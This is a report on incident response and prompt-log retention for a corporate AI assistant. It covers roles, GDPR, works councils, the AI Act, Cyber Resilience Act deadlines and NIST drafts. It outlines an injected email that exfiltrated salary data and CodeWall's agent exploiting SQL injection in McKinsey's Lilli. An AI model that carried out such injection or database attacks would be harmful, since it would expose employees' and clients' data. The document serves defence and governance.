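NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, which it revised in April 2025, offers a usable division. Incident handlers confirm what happened, collect evidence and limit the damage. The owners of affected systems and data advise on priorities and need to know how the response is going. Senior managers may keep the decision on drastic steps, such as shutting down an important service. The guide is not specific to AI, and most of it needs no change. For the example company, it could look like this:

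| Step | In charge | Has to help |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | SOC | Application team, to explain the assistant's log |
| Suspending one user's session | SOC, or the rule automatically | Nobody |
| Suspending the assistant for everyone | A senior manager on call | SOC and application team |
| Removing the planted text | SOC | Application team, for the search index |
| Assessing exposed data | Data owner | SOC and legal team |
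| Changing permissions | Data owner | IT administrators |
| Changing the assistant | Application team | SOC, to repeat the attack as a test |

The company should settle the third row before an attack happens. An analyst who finds an attack at night and has no authority to suspend the assistant will lose time looking for someone who does, but giving analysts unlimited authority might let one of them stop 10,000 people's work over a false alarm.

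One person, normally from the SOC, should keep the case until every step is finished. SOCs often judge themselves by how quickly they close cases, and this one would look finished at noon, when the email was gone and the domain was blocked, even though everyone could still open the salary folder. The case should stay open until the data owner has restricted the folder and a new scan confirms that only 12 people have access.

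## What may an organisation record, and how long may it keep it?

The analyst could trace the salary leak only because the company had recorded the hidden line in the email, the list of retrieved files and the full web addresses that carried the data out. Nobody can tell in advance which of a day's 200,000 prompts will matter, so an investigator would like the company to record everything and keep it for years.

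Such a log also collects the company's secrets in one place. At 20 accidental disclosures a day, it gains 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions somebody's illness, for example when a team leader wants help wording a note about sick leave, those prompts add another 50,000 entries a year. The log also holds passages from the salary files and contracts that the assistant retrieved, without the permissions that protected the originals.

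### The messages in McKinsey's database

On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall used an AI agent that looks for security flaws to test Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database without logging in. The database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text from employees, who use Lilli to discuss clients, finances and mergers.

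The cause was an old kind of flaw unrelated to language models. Lilli had more than 200 documented addresses where programs could send requests, and 22 required no login. One of those 22 saved users' search queries. Its code protected the values in a query against SQL injection in the standard way, but inserted the field names directly into the database command. The agent exploited those names, learning more about the command from each error message until it received real data.

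CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and the figure of 46.5 million counts the messages its agent could reach, not those it read. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the company fixed the flaw within hours. It also says that the company's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention employees' data, although CodeWall says its agent retrieved a real employee identifier.

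McKinsey seems to have kept almost every message. CodeWall says Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt got one answer, the 46.5 million messages the agent found would be nearly four years' worth, and Lilli only launched in 2023. If McKinsey had deleted messages after 30 days, the agent would probably have found one or two million.

CodeWall describes these as chat messages, not a security log. A company that deletes only its security log early may still have the same text in chat histories, developers' traces and backups. The agent could also change the database, so a real intruder could have altered the records investigators would need.

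People tell chatbots very private things. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) says a researcher reported accessing messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, a consumer app, through an exposed database. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, some users had asked the app to write suicide notes or tell them how to kill themselves painlessly. Employees probably confide less in an assistant at work, but their messages are linked to their names.

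Deleting data early does not help much if nobody notices that the stored data is exposed. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the app maker Vyro AI left a server unprotected. The server held only several days of logs, including login tokens, but search engines had indexed it as early as February 2025, so it may have been open for months. Anyone who copied the logs every few days could have built the long history that the company had deleted.

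### What each safeguard costs an investigator

A detector can read every prompt as it passes without anybody storing the text, so a company can inspect far more than it records. For the part it does record, it has several ways to reduce the risk, and each one takes something away from an investigator:

| Choice | What it protects | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only fields such as user, time, files and tools | The wording of every prompt and answer | The attacker's instructions, and proof of what an answer revealed |
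| Redact text before storing it | Details that the software recognises | Any removed detail that turns out to be evidence |
| Encrypt text with keys that another team holds | Text in a stolen copy | Fast searches, and all the text if someone loses the keys |
| Limit who can view text | Staff from curious colleagues and managers | Time, while waiting for approval |
| Store a random sample | Most prompts | Almost any particular incident |
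| Delete text after a short period | Older prompts | Attacks that come to light late |

Fields alone would have shown that the sales manager's assistant retrieved 180 files, six times the usual number, but not that a customer's email contained an instruction.

Redaction can remove details that an analyst needs. Software that masks every email address would hide the attacker's as well as the salesperson's. One remedy is to replace each address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key. The same address always gets the same code, so an analyst who knows an address can calculate its code and find every prompt that contained it. This doesn't protect values that are easy to guess, such as salaries, because anyone with the key could calculate the code for every plausible salary and look for a match. Detectors also miss many personal details, so a redacted log still needs protection.

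If McKinsey's application had encrypted messages before saving them and kept the keys outside the database, the agent would have found unreadable text. Encryption keys also make deletion easier. If each day's text has its own key, destroying that key makes the text unreadable, including every backup copy. However, an analyst searching a month of prompts for one hidden sentence has to get each day's key and decrypt the whole month's text.

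Random sampling helps check the quality of answers but is nearly useless for investigations. The planted email reached the assistant in three people's sessions. If the company stored a random 1% of sessions, it would have about a 3% chance of keeping any of the three.

The company does better if it uses its detectors to decide which text to keep. If it kept every session with at least one of the three weak signals from the correlation rule (a raised injection score, a burst of retrieval or a new domain), it would keep about 800 harmless sessions a day. These contain 4,000 prompts, or 2% of the total. It would also keep about 98% of hijacked sessions. It would have no text from the other 2% of hijacked sessions, which would tend to be the attacks that the detectors are worst at catching.

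Organisations also discover some attacks long after they happen. Microsoft learned of the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, but customers did not hear about it until June. A customer with only 30 days of records could not have checked the earlier months for signs of an attack. A customer that had kept a year of fields, including whether each answer contained an outside image, would have known where to look, even if it had not kept the text.

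The example company could reasonably keep the fields for a year and the encrypted text for 30 days, extending the 30 days after an alert. It would then hold the text of about 4.4 million prompts at any time, compared with 50 million if it kept the text for a full year. An extension should cover the affected sessions and any others that retrieved the same document. Each extension needs an owner and an end date, or text from closed cases will accumulate. Analysts should need a second person's approval to read text, so one approver has to be on call at night. The system should record each viewing.

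### Purpose, necessity and the works council

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to state why it collects personal data, to collect only what that purpose needs, and to delete the data when the purpose no longer needs it. It sets no specific time limit for a log like this, so the company would have to justify the 30 days proposed above, for example by showing how quickly its analysts usually notice an attack.

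The purpose also limits later uses. Suppose the company records prompts to investigate security incidents, and a sales director then asks for a list of staff who use the assistant least. Using the log for that would probably be unlawful without a new justification, because employees were told it was for security, not appraisals. Consent is rarely a good justification for either use, since few employees feel free to refuse. Employers usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which they must weigh against their staff's interests. The GDPR places stricter limits on using data about health and trade union membership, and a full log will pick up both even if the company doesn't want them.

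A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Joint guidelines from European regulators give systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that needs one. Logging every prompt from 10,000 staff would be hard to distinguish from that example. If the log leaks, the company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator.

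These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announces the member states' position on simplifying data protection and incident reporting. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament before it can become law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition might have freed some suppliers from the GDPR when they receive logs that use codes in place of names.

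National law can go further. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, a say in the introduction of any technical system designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers a prompt log with user names. The employer cannot introduce such a log unless the works council agrees or, failing that, a conciliation board approves it.

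In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled under this rule on an employer that had allowed staff to use ChatGPT in a browser with their own accounts. The works council tried to stop this use but lost on this point because the employer received no information about what staff did in ChatGPT. The option that gives a security team the least evidence can therefore be the easiest to introduce.

### Six months of logs under the AI Act

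Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must keep the system's automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Companies that supply these systems have a matching duty (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Systems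 already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An assistant that looks up contracts is probably not high-risk. Software that monitors the staff who use it might be, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A behaviour model that looks for hijacked accounts has a different aim, but using its scores in appraisals would bring it much closer to that category. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, a company would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states may also keep rules that protect workers better, so the German works council still has a say.

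datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. It probably doesn't justify keeping every prompt in full for six months. The Act describes these logs as automatic records of events, so a company could keep the fields for six months and the text for less, if the fields are enough to reconstruct what the system did.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

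Another EU law has already started a much shorter clock. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours
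- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties cover products that were already on sale, even though most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

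The Commission describes the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty as one on manufacturers, and Constantin likewise notes that the Act governs products, not how somebody deploys an agent. Companies that only use AI can easily misread the duty, because NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from the Irish cyber agency, says that "all entities" must now report. The example company would not have to report the sales manager's incident under the Act, though it might have to under the GDPR. If it sold customers a phone app with a built-in assistant, and attackers were exploiting a flaw in that app, it would have 24 hours to report it.

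These deadlines give a manufacturer reason to record useful log fields and to extend retention as soon as an alert comes in. A severe incident may need a final report a month later, when the earliest evidence would already have been deleted from a log kept for only 30 days.

### Fewer limits in the United States

US federal law generally lets an employer monitor messages on its own systems if staff have consented, and employers usually get that consent through a written policy. Since May 2022, New York State has also required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and post a notice where staff can see it. The penalty is at most $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. The employer does not have to show that the monitoring is necessary, assess its effects or negotiate with anyone. The example company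 could probably introduce its full log in New York within weeks, but it might need months of talks in Germany.

American courts can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve outputs ended that September. A company that promises staff 30-day deletion should therefore say that a lawsuit may override it, and be able to preserve the relevant records without keeping everyone's.

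### What NIST has published so far

The US standards agency NIST is drafting guidance for AI that builds on two finished documents: its Cybersecurity Framework and its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI. NIST issued it as a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a further public draft. For AI applications that rely on outside services, the draft recommends logging "requests, responses, metadata, and relevant metrics". It also suggests monitoring AI traffic separately from other traffic and recording settings such as detection thresholds, so that an investigator can tell why a detector did or did not trigger.

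In its advice on using AI for cyber defence, the same draft recommends minimising sensitive data in prompts, redacting at runtime and considering tamper protection for logs. A log of complete requests and responses will contain any sensitive data that the redaction missed, and the entries on logging give no retention period. A company that follows the draft still has to decide how to reconcile full logging with minimising sensitive data.

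The controls for AI are further behind. NIST plans separate sets of controls, called overlays, for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and one annotated outline. The outline, which NIST (2026) describes as a discussion draft, covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, but not chatbots or agents.

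Until the overlays arrive, the existing catalogue is still useful despite its age. One of its controls requires an organisation to set its own retention period for audit records, long enough to support investigations and meet legal duties. An optional addition limits the personal information in those records.

### How much to monitor

Supporters of broad monitoring point out that most leaks look like ordinary work. Megas and colleagues recommend monitoring how personnel use internal and external AI tools, to find adverse events or the sharing of sensitive data. A company that monitored only people it already suspected would miss the employee who innocently pastes a customer's bank details into an AI tool, and could not warn the employee or the customer.

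The best-known statement of the opposing view is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had read an engineer's messages, including intimate ones to the engineer's fiancée, on an account meant for customers, and dismissed the engineer for using the account privately. The court held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It did not forbid monitoring, but asked whether the employer had given notice in advance, had a good reason, could have used a less intrusive method and had limited who saw the results.

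Trade unions add that employees, too, need access to the data. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the proposed GDPR changes would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have defended their rights at work by using the right to request their data.

Security is also a reason to record less, because a company cannot leak conversations it never stored. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* (2026) discusses a Sears Home Services exposure that left customers' chats and voice recordings open to the public. It blames rushed or misconfigured AI deployments at Sears and McKinsey for making sensitive conversations easy targets.

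There is little evidence on how monitoring changes the way staff use AI. Most people in a global survey that Canale and Soulis cite had avoided revealing their use of AI, but the survey cannot show whether monitoring was the reason. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that page views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This suggests that people avoid sensitive questions when they think somebody is watching, although monitoring by an employer may have a different effect. Employees who stop asking the company's assistant about harassment or illness may well ask a personal chatbot instead and include work details.

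In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic performance monitoring improved performance, but they did find that it increased stress. The studies measured work output rather than data leaks, so they do not show whether security monitoring prevents leaks.

There is a strong case for having software check every prompt, because anyone can leak data by accident. The case for storing every prompt for years or letting managers read them is much weaker, since neither does much to prevent a leak. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The example company could tell staff which fields it keeps, when it deletes the text, who can read it and that nobody will use it in appraisals. A German works council would probably demand most of this.
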